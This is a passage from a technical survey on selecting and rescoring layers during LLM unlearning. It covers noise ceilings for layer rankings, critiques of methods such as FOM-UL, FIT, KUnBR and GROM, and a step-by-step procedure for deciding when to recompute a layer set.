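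An unlearning request that contains only one short text is hard to split in half. TOFU is easier to use because each author has 20 question-answer pairs, which can be split into two sets of ten. Averaging over many random splits makes the result less dependent on any one split.

The wording of the probes should also stay fixed. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found two groups of sentence templates for the same grammar task whose circuits in GPT-2 small had almost no edges in common. An analyst who rephrased the probes between checkpoints could therefore mistake a change of wording for a change in the model. If the analysis covers several formats, giving each its own fixed probe set is safer.

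Within one unlearning request, it makes sense to save models at set levels of forgetting, such as when the average probability of the answers falls to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, rather than after a set number of updates, because update counts aren't comparable between gradient ascent and NPO.

For continual unlearning, the analyst can score several requests on each of several saved models and arrange the scores in a grid with a row per model and a column per request. Scores vary along a row because the texts differ and down a column because the model has changed. FIT computes only the diagonal, where the text and the model change together. Scoring ten requests on ten versions of Llama-3-8B would take 3,300 forward passes with leave-one-out masking, or twice that with separate halves.

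Some columns should contain text that the model learned but that no request targets. If the ranking for this text changes as much as the ranking for the forgotten text, the drift isn't specific to what the model forgot.

### What to report

Rank correlation uses all the layers, so it can stay high even when the top layers change. Suppose the layers in positions 5–8 of a 32-layer ranking swap places with those in positions 9–12. Half of the top eight are replaced, but Spearman's rank correlation is still 0.98. Conversely, if the top eight stay in order and the other 24 are shuffled randomly, the correlation averages only 0.58, even though a method that updates the top eight would choose the same layers.

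Top-K overlap measures that choice directly, as a count or as Jaccard overlap. Near-ties at the cut-off can lower the overlap even when the scores barely change, so the analyst should also report the original top eight layers' share of the total score at each checkpoint. If two of those layers drop out of the top set but the group's share falls only from 60% to 58%, little has changed. If the share falls from 60% to 35%, the score has moved to other layers. The analyst should report signed scores in a separate table.

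These comparisons should exclude collapsed models. A model that produces gibberish can have a very different ranking, but we can learn little about successful unlearning from that difference. Collapse can occur early. In Xu and colleagues' results, gradient ascent reduced Llama-3-8B's retain utility to zero within 60 requests. Qwen3-14B's retain utility was 0.68 after 60 requests, 0.27 after 120, and zero by 180.

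Whether a checkpoint counts as collapsed depends on the test used. After 300 requests with NPO, Llama-3-8B had a retain utility of only 0.09 but scored 58% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The model had lost the retained texts but kept most of its general knowledge. With gradient ascent plus a retain loss, retain utility was 0.01 after 60 requests and 0.48 after 300, so excluding the whole run because of one bad checkpoint would discard usable models. The analyst should set the threshold for collapse before looking at the layer scores and report which checkpoints are excluded.

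### A worked example with 32 layers

Suppose a model has 32 layers and we compare top sets of eight. Two sets of eight drawn at random share $8 \times 8 / 32 = 2$ layers on average. Suppose also that, on the original model, the top sets from two samples of the same data share 7 layers. The invented figures below show two possible outcomes after unlearning.

| Comparison of top-eight sets | Ranking mostly stays | Ranking mostly changes |
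|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2 | 2 |
| Same model, different samples (noise ceiling) | 7 | 7 |
| Same model, different requests | 4 | 4 |
| Original and unlearned model, same data | 6 | 3 |
| Original model and model trained on unrelated text | 6 | 6 |

An overlap of 6 is four fifths of the way from chance to the noise ceiling. Random sets share six or more layers less than once in a thousand draws, so the ranking has clearly kept much of its structure. Detecting whether it has changed at all requires knowing the spread of the ceiling. If repeated splits on the original model give overlaps between 6 and 8, an overlap of 6 is no evidence of change. The ranking could still have changed, since an experiment with that much noise can't detect the replacement of a single layer.

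The stable layers may also be cornerstone layers, which score high on any text, so stability alone doesn't show that they are specific to the forget set.

With an overlap of 3, the original ranking is a poor guide to which layers score highest now, because random sets share three or more layers 31% of the time. Training on unrelated text left an overlap of 6, so ordinary drift from training doesn't explain the drop after unlearning.

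Even in the second column, the result doesn't show that the knowledge moved to other layers, because the model may now give more weight to the errors on different tokens, or the updated layers' masking scores may be passing through zero. Signed scores and the original layers' share of the total help distinguish these cases.

The row for different requests matters for continual unlearning. Suppose FIT's top sets for requests 1 and 200 share four layers, and the top sets for two requests on the unchanged original model also share four. The different text of the requests could then account for the whole difference between FIT's two sets.

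If the noise ceiling were 3, an analyst could not tell from an overlap of 3 after unlearning whether there had been any drift. The analyst would need more probe data or a less noisy score.

### Gradients during unlearning

A limited search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that ran the full experiment, which would score every layer on fixed text at successive unlearning checkpoints and compare the results with a noise ceiling. FOM-UL doesn't provide this data because Ranjan and colleagues compute their ranking only once, on a fixed batch of examples.

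*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* comes closest to measuring stability across unlearning steps. It tracks several unlearning objectives over about 60 optimiser updates while Llama-2-7B unlearns 5% of TOFU. At each update it measures the G-effect, which is the dot product of the unlearning objective's gradient and the gradient of the prediction loss on chosen data. Under gradient ascent, the objective is the forget loss with its sign reversed, so the G-effect on the forget set equals minus the squared gradient norm of the forget loss. Its value for a group of layers is therefore a layer attribution score for that group.

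Under gradient ascent, the G-effect on the forget set fell from about 0 to −350,000, reaching its most extreme values between updates 20 and 40, then returned towards zero. Layers 1–11 had much larger values than the middle and deep groups, and also had the largest values under NPO. The output matrix had large values under gradient ascent but negligible ones under NPO, so the pattern depends partly on the objective.

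The paper attributes the growth under gradient ascent to a factor of $1/p$, which increases as the model becomes less confident. But that factor multiplies the gradient of the probability, which shrinks at the same time. At the logit, their product is $1-p$, which can't exceed 1, so once $p$ has fallen to 0.10, the gradient there can grow by only another 11%. Much larger growth in a layer's score must therefore come from other tokens, a new direction of error or changed weights, any of which can alter the ranking.

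These curves support a rough claim that early layers as a group keep the largest gradients, but they can't show that the same layers within that group always rank highest. If the leading layers changed from 1–5 to 6–10, the total for the early group could stay the same. The paper also gives no noise ceiling.

The model had probably collapsed for much of the gradient-ascent run. In the paper's benchmark on the same task, gradient ascent reduced TOFU's utility score from 0.63 to 0, even with an added loss to protect other data. NPO left the score at 0.53, so the NPO curves are more relevant. However, the G-effect for NPO includes the NPO weight, which quickly fell from 1 to nearly 0. A shrinking G-effect under NPO therefore doesn't mean that the gradient of the forget loss has shrunk.

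*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares the hidden states of a fine-tuned model and its unlearned version on the same inputs in five languages. The hidden states were very similar through the first two thirds of the layers, with a slightly larger change for Chinese, and diverged sharply in the last third. This is consistent with the large early-layer gradients, because changes to hidden states build up with depth. The comparison uses only the start and end of unlearning, so it can't show when the change happened.

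In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) follow individual layers during training. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to unlearn toxic language, updating nine layers spread over the early, middle and late parts of each model. The loss at each layer is the squared dot product of the hidden state with a direction that indicates toxicity. The loss in early layers started relatively low and stayed low or fell further.

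This loss measures how far each layer is from the training target, not how much the layer matters to the output. It also grows with the length of the hidden state vector, so layers with longer vectors can have a larger loss even at the same angle to the toxicity direction.

A 2025 study by Du and colleagues, cited by Atil and colleagues, found that the places where models store facts remain largely stable between base models and their post-trained versions, while directions associated with refusing requests change much more. This gives some reason to expect the locations of facts to stay stable during unlearning, although post-training, unlike unlearning, isn't designed to erase facts.

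### KUnBR and "cover layers"

Guo, Wen and colleagues, in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, propose a way unlearning could distort layer scores. They argue that existing methods mainly change a few "cover layers", which stop harmful knowledge from reaching the output. The knowledge remains in other layers, and the cover layers obstruct the gradients that could remove it. If they are right, a layer could lose its high gradient score while still storing the text.

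Their method, KUnBR, works in four stages:

1. Update the whole model briefly, raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set.
2. Score each layer by the average L1 norm of its forget gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). Add up the scores within blocks of neighbouring layers and select the highest-scoring blocks.
3. Insert one selected block into the original model, freeze all the other layers and unlearn again.
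4. Return the block to the unlearned model and repeat with the next one.

The scores rise sharply in the last two layers. Guo, Wen and colleagues suspect this reflects those layers' role in producing the output, so they exclude the blocks that contain these layers.

The re-insertion step was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by removing it from the method. The table shows accuracy on the forget set after unlearning and again after a relearning attack.

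| Forget set | With re-insertion | Without re-insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Random Birthdays | 36.9%, then 43.9% | 64.9%, then 80.2% |
| WMDP | 29.2%, then 38.8% | 30.5%, then 62.4% |
| Years | 25.9%, then 36.0% | 25.9%, then 68.3% |
| MMLU | 16.5%, then 28.0% | 35.0%, then 57.6% |

The result for Years is especially useful because both versions had the same accuracy before the attack. Re-insertion clearly made the knowledge harder to recover. Extra computing time is unlikely to explain this, since unlearning took 17 minutes with KUnBR and 20 with the method that the ablation falls back to. The result still calls for caution, because when Guo, Wen and colleagues varied the number and size of the blocks on Years, accuracy after the attack ranged from 15% to 50% without a clear pattern.

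These results don't establish that cover layers obstruct gradients. Each re-inserted block has to prevent recall while the surrounding layers still come from the original model, so the finished model may have several separate barriers to recall. That could make it more resistant to retraining even if gradients had flowed freely throughout.

The size of the gradient at the logits is also evidence against the proposed explanation. Putting a block into the original model restores some of its confidence in the answers, which shrinks this gradient by the $1-p$ rule. To test for obstruction, an analyst could restore the original weights of the suspected cover layers in the unlearned model, then measure the gradients in the layers below. Dividing each token's gradient by $1-p$ would remove the effect of confidence.

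KUnBR computes its scores after the first round of unlearning, when cover layers should already exist. By the paper's account, those layers could distort the scores used to select blocks. Selecting blocks by score still lowered forget accuracy more than selecting blocks near the input, near the output or spread evenly through the model. But the paper gives no matching scores from before unlearning, so we can't tell whether the ranking changed.

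### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a design close to the one needed for unlearning. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematics problem and used EAP-IG to find circuits in the original model and ten later checkpoints. They ran EAP-IG on a fifth of the data, which they had kept out of training, and included 5% of the model's edges in each circuit.

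The circuits changed less with each successive checkpoint. For the three tasks in the main comparison, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes (attention heads and MLPs), relative to their numbers in the initial circuit. New nodes appeared mostly in the middle and later layers, while the early layers changed little.

The final circuit may not resemble the first even if changes between neighbouring checkpoints shrink. For example, if a new layer replaces one of the original top eight at each checkpoint, neighbouring sets always share seven layers, but none of the original layers remain after eight replacements. Every checkpoint therefore needs a comparison with the original model as well as with the previous checkpoint.

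The nodes may also be stable largely because of how the circuits are built. The counting method that gives 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small gives about 230,000 edges between some 400 nodes in Pythia-1.4B, so a circuit with 5% of the edges has about 11,500. A node leaves the circuit only when it loses all its edges, so it can become much less important and still remain. The continued presence of the same nodes is therefore weak evidence that layer scores are stable.

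Wang and colleagues also changed the numbers or operators in 10% to 90% of the probe data and measured how many circuit edges stayed the same. Circuits in the pre-trained model were much more robust to this than circuits in a model with random weights. The test could serve as a rough noise ceiling, but they didn't compare its results with the changes between checkpoints. Their models were learning to solve problems, which raised the probabilities of the right answers. Unlearning lowers those probabilities and may add components that suppress an answer, so it could change the circuits differently.

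### How much EAP-IG varies on one model

Part of the change between checkpoints could come from EAP-IG itself. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the circuits it finds vary when the model stays fixed. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three simple language tasks. For each task, they drew 100 new datasets from the original examples, with replacement, and repeated the whole procedure on each.

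The resulting circuits had an average pairwise Jaccard overlap of 0.561 across models and tasks. Two sets of equal size with that overlap share 72% of their members, or about 5.8 layers for a top set of eight. If layer rankings were as noisy as these circuits, finding six of the original top eight layers still in the top eight after unlearning would not be evidence of change.

Layer scores are probably less noisy than scores for single edges, because adding up many edges can average out some of their errors. But errors that push many edges in the same direction would remain, and the study didn't measure rankings of whole layers. Circuits in the Llama models varied more than those in GPT-2 small, so a noise ceiling from a small model may be too high for a larger one.

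Some of the variation comes from the inputs. When Méloux and colleagues calculated each edge's true effect in GPT-2 small without a gradient approximation, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With the simpler EAP approximation, it often exceeded the mean. A more exact score would reduce this variation but not remove it.

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two sets of eight layers that share seven have a Jaccard overlap of 0.78, so the ceiling in the worked example would just miss that standard. But the standard was meant for circuits, and an experiment that misses it can still be useful, because an overlap of 3 is far below a ceiling of 7.

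A less noisy method would make smaller changes visible. Wu and colleagues propose one, CEAP, which changes how EAP-IG combines gradients along the path between two prompts. CEAP multiplies the change in an activation over each segment of the path by the gradient at the start of that segment, then adds up the results, whereas EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient.

Suppose a path has five segments, with gradients of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, and an activation rises from 0 to 1 entirely in the last segment. EAP-IG gives a score of 0.8, although the output doesn't respond to the activation in that segment. CEAP gives a score of 0.

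For each task, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 examples from a pool of about 10,000. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. The tests covered GPT-2 and Pythia models on short, artificial prompts. Whether CEAP would also raise the noise ceiling for layer scores on a forget set is untested, but researchers could check this on one unchanged model before any unlearning run.

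## Choosing the layers once or recomputing them

Published experiments don't yet show how long a layer ranking stays valid during unlearning, so designers of layer-selective methods have to guess. FOM-UL ranks the layers once, before unlearning starts, while FIT ranks them again for every request. GROM keeps its chosen layers but recomputes their inputs as it edits.

### Ranking once

FOM-UL measures each layer's forget-to-retain gradient ratio on a small data sample and starts with the layers whose ratio exceeds a threshold, up to a maximum number. When forgetting is insufficient, it unlocks the next layer in the original order, which Ranjan and colleagues keep fixed "for stability and determinism".

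A fixed order makes a run reproducible, but FOM-UL would follow it even if a second sample of data, or the partly unlearned model, gave a completely different order. Ranjan and colleagues mention recomputing the ratio at each expansion as an optional ablation but report no results for it. That experiment would take little compute with gradient scores.

Rescoring could matter when one layer backs up another. Suppose layers A, B and C have ratios of 5, 3 and 1, and C holds a copy of what A stores. After training disables A, C's ratio might rise to 4, but FOM-UL would still unlock B next.

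Ranjan and colleagues also prove a lemma to support expansion. For a small update and a given limit on the change in retain loss, adding layers can't reduce the best forgetting the update could achieve. This is true of any added layer, including one chosen at random, so the lemma doesn't justify the order in which layers are added.

### FOM-UL's results

The main results come from TOFU's world-facts questions. On Llama-3.2-1B, FOM-UL reduced verbatim reproduction of the forget set from 58.0 to 12.4, measured by text overlap out of 100, and utility on the retain set stayed at 29.0. LUNAR, a method that redirects internal activations, reduced reproduction to 12.8 but lowered utility to 20.6.

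The full version of FOM-UL also includes a loss that pushes the model's outputs on forget prompts away from the original ones, so these figures don't isolate the effect of layer selection. In a closer comparison, reproduction was 20.6 when NPO with a retain loss updated the whole model and 15.8 when it updated only FOM-UL's layers, with almost the same utility (23.6 and 23.4).

Some of the reported numbers call for caution:

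- The original Llama-3.2-1B has exactly the same four scores on TOFU, BBC news, the Harry Potter books and KnowUnDo, a privacy and copyright benchmark. Separate measurements on four datasets would almost never agree this closely.
- The privacy score compares how well an attack identifies forget examples in the unlearned model and in a retrained one. By the published formula, the original model's score of 0.88 requires the attack to score at most 0.12 on the retrained model, where guessing would give 0.5.
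- Ranjan and colleagues give 0.05 as an example of the reproduction level at which expansion stops. The finished model was still at 0.124, so expansion must have ended under a looser threshold or for another reason, such as the limit on training time.

They also compared several choices of layers in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16.

| Layers updated | Verbatim reproduction | Retain utility |
|---|---|---|
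| None | 58.0 | 29.0 |
| Top 1 | 23.5 | 28.5 |
| Top 2 | 19.0 | 28.9 |
| Top 4 | 14.2 | 29.1 |
| Top 8 | 13.0 | 29.0 |
| 12 from all depths | 12.8 | 28.0 |
| Four early layers | 48.0 | 20.5 |
| Automatic expansion | 12.4 | 29.0 |

The four early layers were clearly a bad choice, but a rule such as "update four late layers" might have worked as well as choosing layers by score. The top-scoring layers were mostly in the middle and late parts of the model, and the comparison includes no random set or fixed late block. Updating only the top-scoring layer, which was near the end of the model, removed more than half of the reproduction, whereas MUTE's updates to layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B barely changed its answers.

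Most of the forgetting came from the first four layers added, and adding four more gained only 1.2 points. Adding the later layers in an outdated order would therefore have made little difference in this test.

FOM-UL's efficiency figures are harder to accept. Ranjan and colleagues report 7 million trainable parameters for Llama-2 7B, where a whole layer has about 202 million weights. They explain that FOM-UL trains only some of the projection matrices in the selected layers, but even one attention projection is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16.8 million weights. Training small added matrices, as in LoRA, could give a total as low as 7 million, but the published update rule changes the layer's own weights.

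The memory figures have a similar problem. The same comparison lists 8 GB for NPO on all 7 billion parameters, although the weights alone take more than 13 GB at 16 bits each. Xu and colleagues measured 82 GB for NPO on the chat version of this model.

### Ranking for every request

In support of FIT's schedule, Xu and colleagues write that parameter-level masks cannot adapt to "shifting influence patterns". They give this as the reason relearning can reverse the deletions made by PISCES, a method that removes concepts by masking particular features. They don't measure how much layer scores shift. In their tests, PISCES collapsed on Llama-3-8B within 60 requests, but it differs from FIT in much more than its fixed masks.

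FIT might need a new ranking for each request even if unlearning never changed the model, because every request brings new text. Three versions of FIT would separate the two reasons for rescoring:

1. Use one set of eight layers for all 300 requests, chosen from average scores on a sample of texts.
2. Choose a new set for each request, but compute the scores on the original model.
3. Choose a new set for each request on the current model, as FIT does now.

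Any gain from version 1 to version 2 would show how much it helps to adapt to the text, and any further gain from version 3 would show how much it helps to follow changes in the model. Xu and colleagues ran only version 3. Version 2 is useful for research but impractical for privacy requests, because the provider would have to keep a model that still contains the data it was asked to delete.

The ALKN method also adapts as requests arrive. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as adjusting the unlearning gradients to limit the damage that builds up over successive tasks. Xu and colleagues note that it requires resource-intensive inspection of gradients. They class it as a parameter-level method, so it adapts at a finer level than a ranking of whole layers.

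Wuerkaixi and colleagues report that ALKN keeps over 95% of the model's utility, while some other methods lose all of it. According to Xu and colleagues, earlier work on continual unlearning, including ALKN, typically tested fewer than ten requests. In their longer runs on Llama-3-8B, ALKN was slightly ahead of FIT after 120 requests (retain utility of 0.76 against 0.71) but behind after 300 (0.62 against 0.71). On Llama-2-7B-chat, ALKN used 141 GB of GPU memory and FIT used 42 GB.

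FIT's lead after 300 requests is weak evidence for rescoring layers, because FIT also filters out repeated text and switches between unlearning objectives. When Xu and colleagues removed the switching, retain utility after 300 requests fell from 0.71 to 0.07, a much larger drop than when they removed layer selection.

### Fixed layers with new inputs

GROM calculates its edits directly instead of training the model. For the output matrix of an MLP, it finds the change $P$ that minimises

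$$\frac{w_r}{r}\lVert P X_r\rVert_F^2 + \frac{w_f}{s}\lVert P X_f - D\rVert_F^2 + \mu \lVert P\rVert_F^2.$$

The columns of $X_r$ and $X_f$ are the inputs that the matrix receives at the $r$ retain positions and $s$ forget positions, and $D$ is the desired change in its output on forget data. The first term protects the retain data, the second produces the desired change, and the third keeps the edit small. The weights $w_r$, $w_f$ and $\mu$ set the balance. The solution is

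$$P^* = \frac{w_f}{s} D X_f^\top A^{-1}, \qquad A = \frac{w_r}{r}X_rX_r^\top + \frac{w_f}{s}X_fX_f^\top + \mu I.$$

The edit GROM solves for at each layer depends on that layer's inputs, which change when an earlier layer is edited. Suppose a matrix is a single number that receives an input of 1, and its output should fall by 2. The edit is −2. If an edit to an earlier layer has halved the input to 0.5, the same edit lowers the output by only 1. GROM therefore edits one layer, runs the data through the model again, and solves for the next layer. It recomputes the inputs after each edit, but not the logit-lens scores used to select the band.

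*GROM* also compares the selected band with other choices of layers. The score combines forgetting with retained utility, and higher is better. The maximum is 1 for TOFU and 100 for MUSE.

| Layers edited | TOFU, 5% | TOFU, 10% | MUSE News | MUSE Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected band (4–6 layers) | 0.790 | 0.747 | 55.5 | 76.3 |
| Same number, random | 0.492 | 0.705 | 49.1 | 71.6 |
| Same number, earliest | 0.494 | 0.492 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
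| Last two of the band | 0.723 | 0.716 | 44.2 | 64.7 |
| Wider band (8–12 layers) | 0.735 | 0.740 | 45.5 | 72.3 |

Unlike the tests of FOM-UL and FIT, this one includes a random control, and the selected band beat it on all four benchmarks. But the test used only one random draw per benchmark, and the drawn layers were scattered, while the selected band is an unbroken run of late layers. Another late block of the same width would be a closer comparison. The other settings also stayed fixed, which probably favours the selected band because the researchers had tuned them for it.

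Widening a set is an alternative to rescoring it, but on MUSE News, widening the band from four layers to eight lowered the score by ten points (last row). This may be partly because GROM applies the same edit strength to every layer, so editing eight layers changes the output more than editing four. A wider set therefore needs a new edit strength or learning rate.

### What rescoring costs

Ranking the layers of a 32-layer model once with leave-one-out masking takes 33 forward passes on one batch. Recomputing the ranking for each of 300 requests, with one batch per request, takes 9,900.

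Storing the residual stream from the normal run cuts the computation roughly in half. Masking layer 20, for example, doesn't change anything below it, so the program can use the stored values and restart from layer 21. Averaged over all layers, this reduces 33 passes to the equivalent of about 17.

The total compute also depends on the length of the text. Many of FIT's requests are shorter than 100 tokens. At 100 tokens each, all 9,900 passes would process 990,000 tokens, which is a small job for a modern GPU. For a forget set of a million tokens, one ranking on the full text would process 33 million tokens, so an analyst would normally score a sample.

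A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so the 33 forward passes needed for the ranking take about as long as 11 full training updates on the same text. If an unlearning request needs only five updates, the ranking takes longer than the unlearning. Gradient scores take much less compute, equivalent to about six forward passes for one batch each of forget and retain data.

### The risks of each choice

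A set of layers chosen once can miss knowledge in other layers, either because later requests concern different material or because unlearning has changed which layers matter. The model may then stop giving the original answer while a frozen layer still holds the fact. Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge stored in several places may require a larger set.

If the selected layers change between requests, updates can spread over the whole model even though each request changes only a quarter of it. If every request selected eight of 32 layers at random, about 30 layers would have changed after ten requests. If four layers were always the same and the other four were random, about 31 would have changed after 20 requests. The selection would eventually include early layers, which did badly in both comparisons above.

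Using a fixed set of layers limits where damage can occur but not how much, and changing more layers doesn't necessarily increase total drift. Suppose each of 300 requests moves eight selected layers by one unit each. A fixed set moves the same eight layers 300 times each, while an evenly rotating set moves 32 layers 75 times each. If all the moves within a layer point the same way, the whole model ends up 849 units from its starting point with the fixed set and 424 with the rotating one. If the directions are unrelated, the distance is about 49 units in both cases.

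A fixed set also keeps twenty-four layers identical to the original, so engineers can store only the eight changed layers for each new version and know which layers to check if an ability disappears.

Concentrating the updates might also help them survive quantisation, which rounds weights to fewer bits. A weight that moves by half a rounding step has about an even chance of ending up at a different rounded value. Ranjan and colleagues found that 5.6% of the weights FOM-UL updated in Llama-3.2-1B moved at least half a 4-bit step, compared with 0.7% under gradient ascent on the whole model. The benefit for forgetting was less clear. Quantising to 4 bits raised verbatim reproduction after FOM-UL from 12.4 to 24.4, close to the 24.2 for SURE with NPO, a rival method that makes sparse updates.

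### A procedure for deciding

The procedure below uses a few measurements to choose between keeping a fixed set of layers and recomputing the set over time. It assumes a 32-layer model, sets made up of the eight highest-scoring layers, and a long series of unlearning requests.

1. **Measure the noise ceiling on the original model.** If it is close to chance, use more text or a less noisy score, because rescoring would mostly follow noise.
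2. **Compare different requests on the original model.** If the overlap of their top sets is close to the ceiling, use one set for all requests. If they agree only within a category, such as personal records or source code, use one set per category. Otherwise, choose a set for each request.
3. **Rescore fixed probe text at a few checkpoints.** Checkpoints after 10, 30, 100 and 300 requests, plus the original model, take 5 × 2 × 33 = 330 passes with two halves of one batch. That is a thirtieth of the cost of rescoring at every request.
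4. **Keep the set if the overlap stays within the range of the ceiling.**
5. **If the overlap falls below that range, check how much of the total score the old layers still hold.** If their share has barely changed, near-ties probably explain the new ranking and the old set can stay. If a few other layers have gained a large share, add them and retune the strength of the updates. If most of the score has moved, compute a new ranking and check again sooner.
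6. **Test the new set before adopting it.** Starting from the same checkpoint, process the next requests with the old set, the new set and several random sets of the same size. Compare forgetting, retained ability and recovery after relearning, and include facts from early requests in the relearning test. If the old set does as well as the new one, keep it even though the scores have changed. If random sets do as well as both, stop rescoring and choose a fixed set for convenience.
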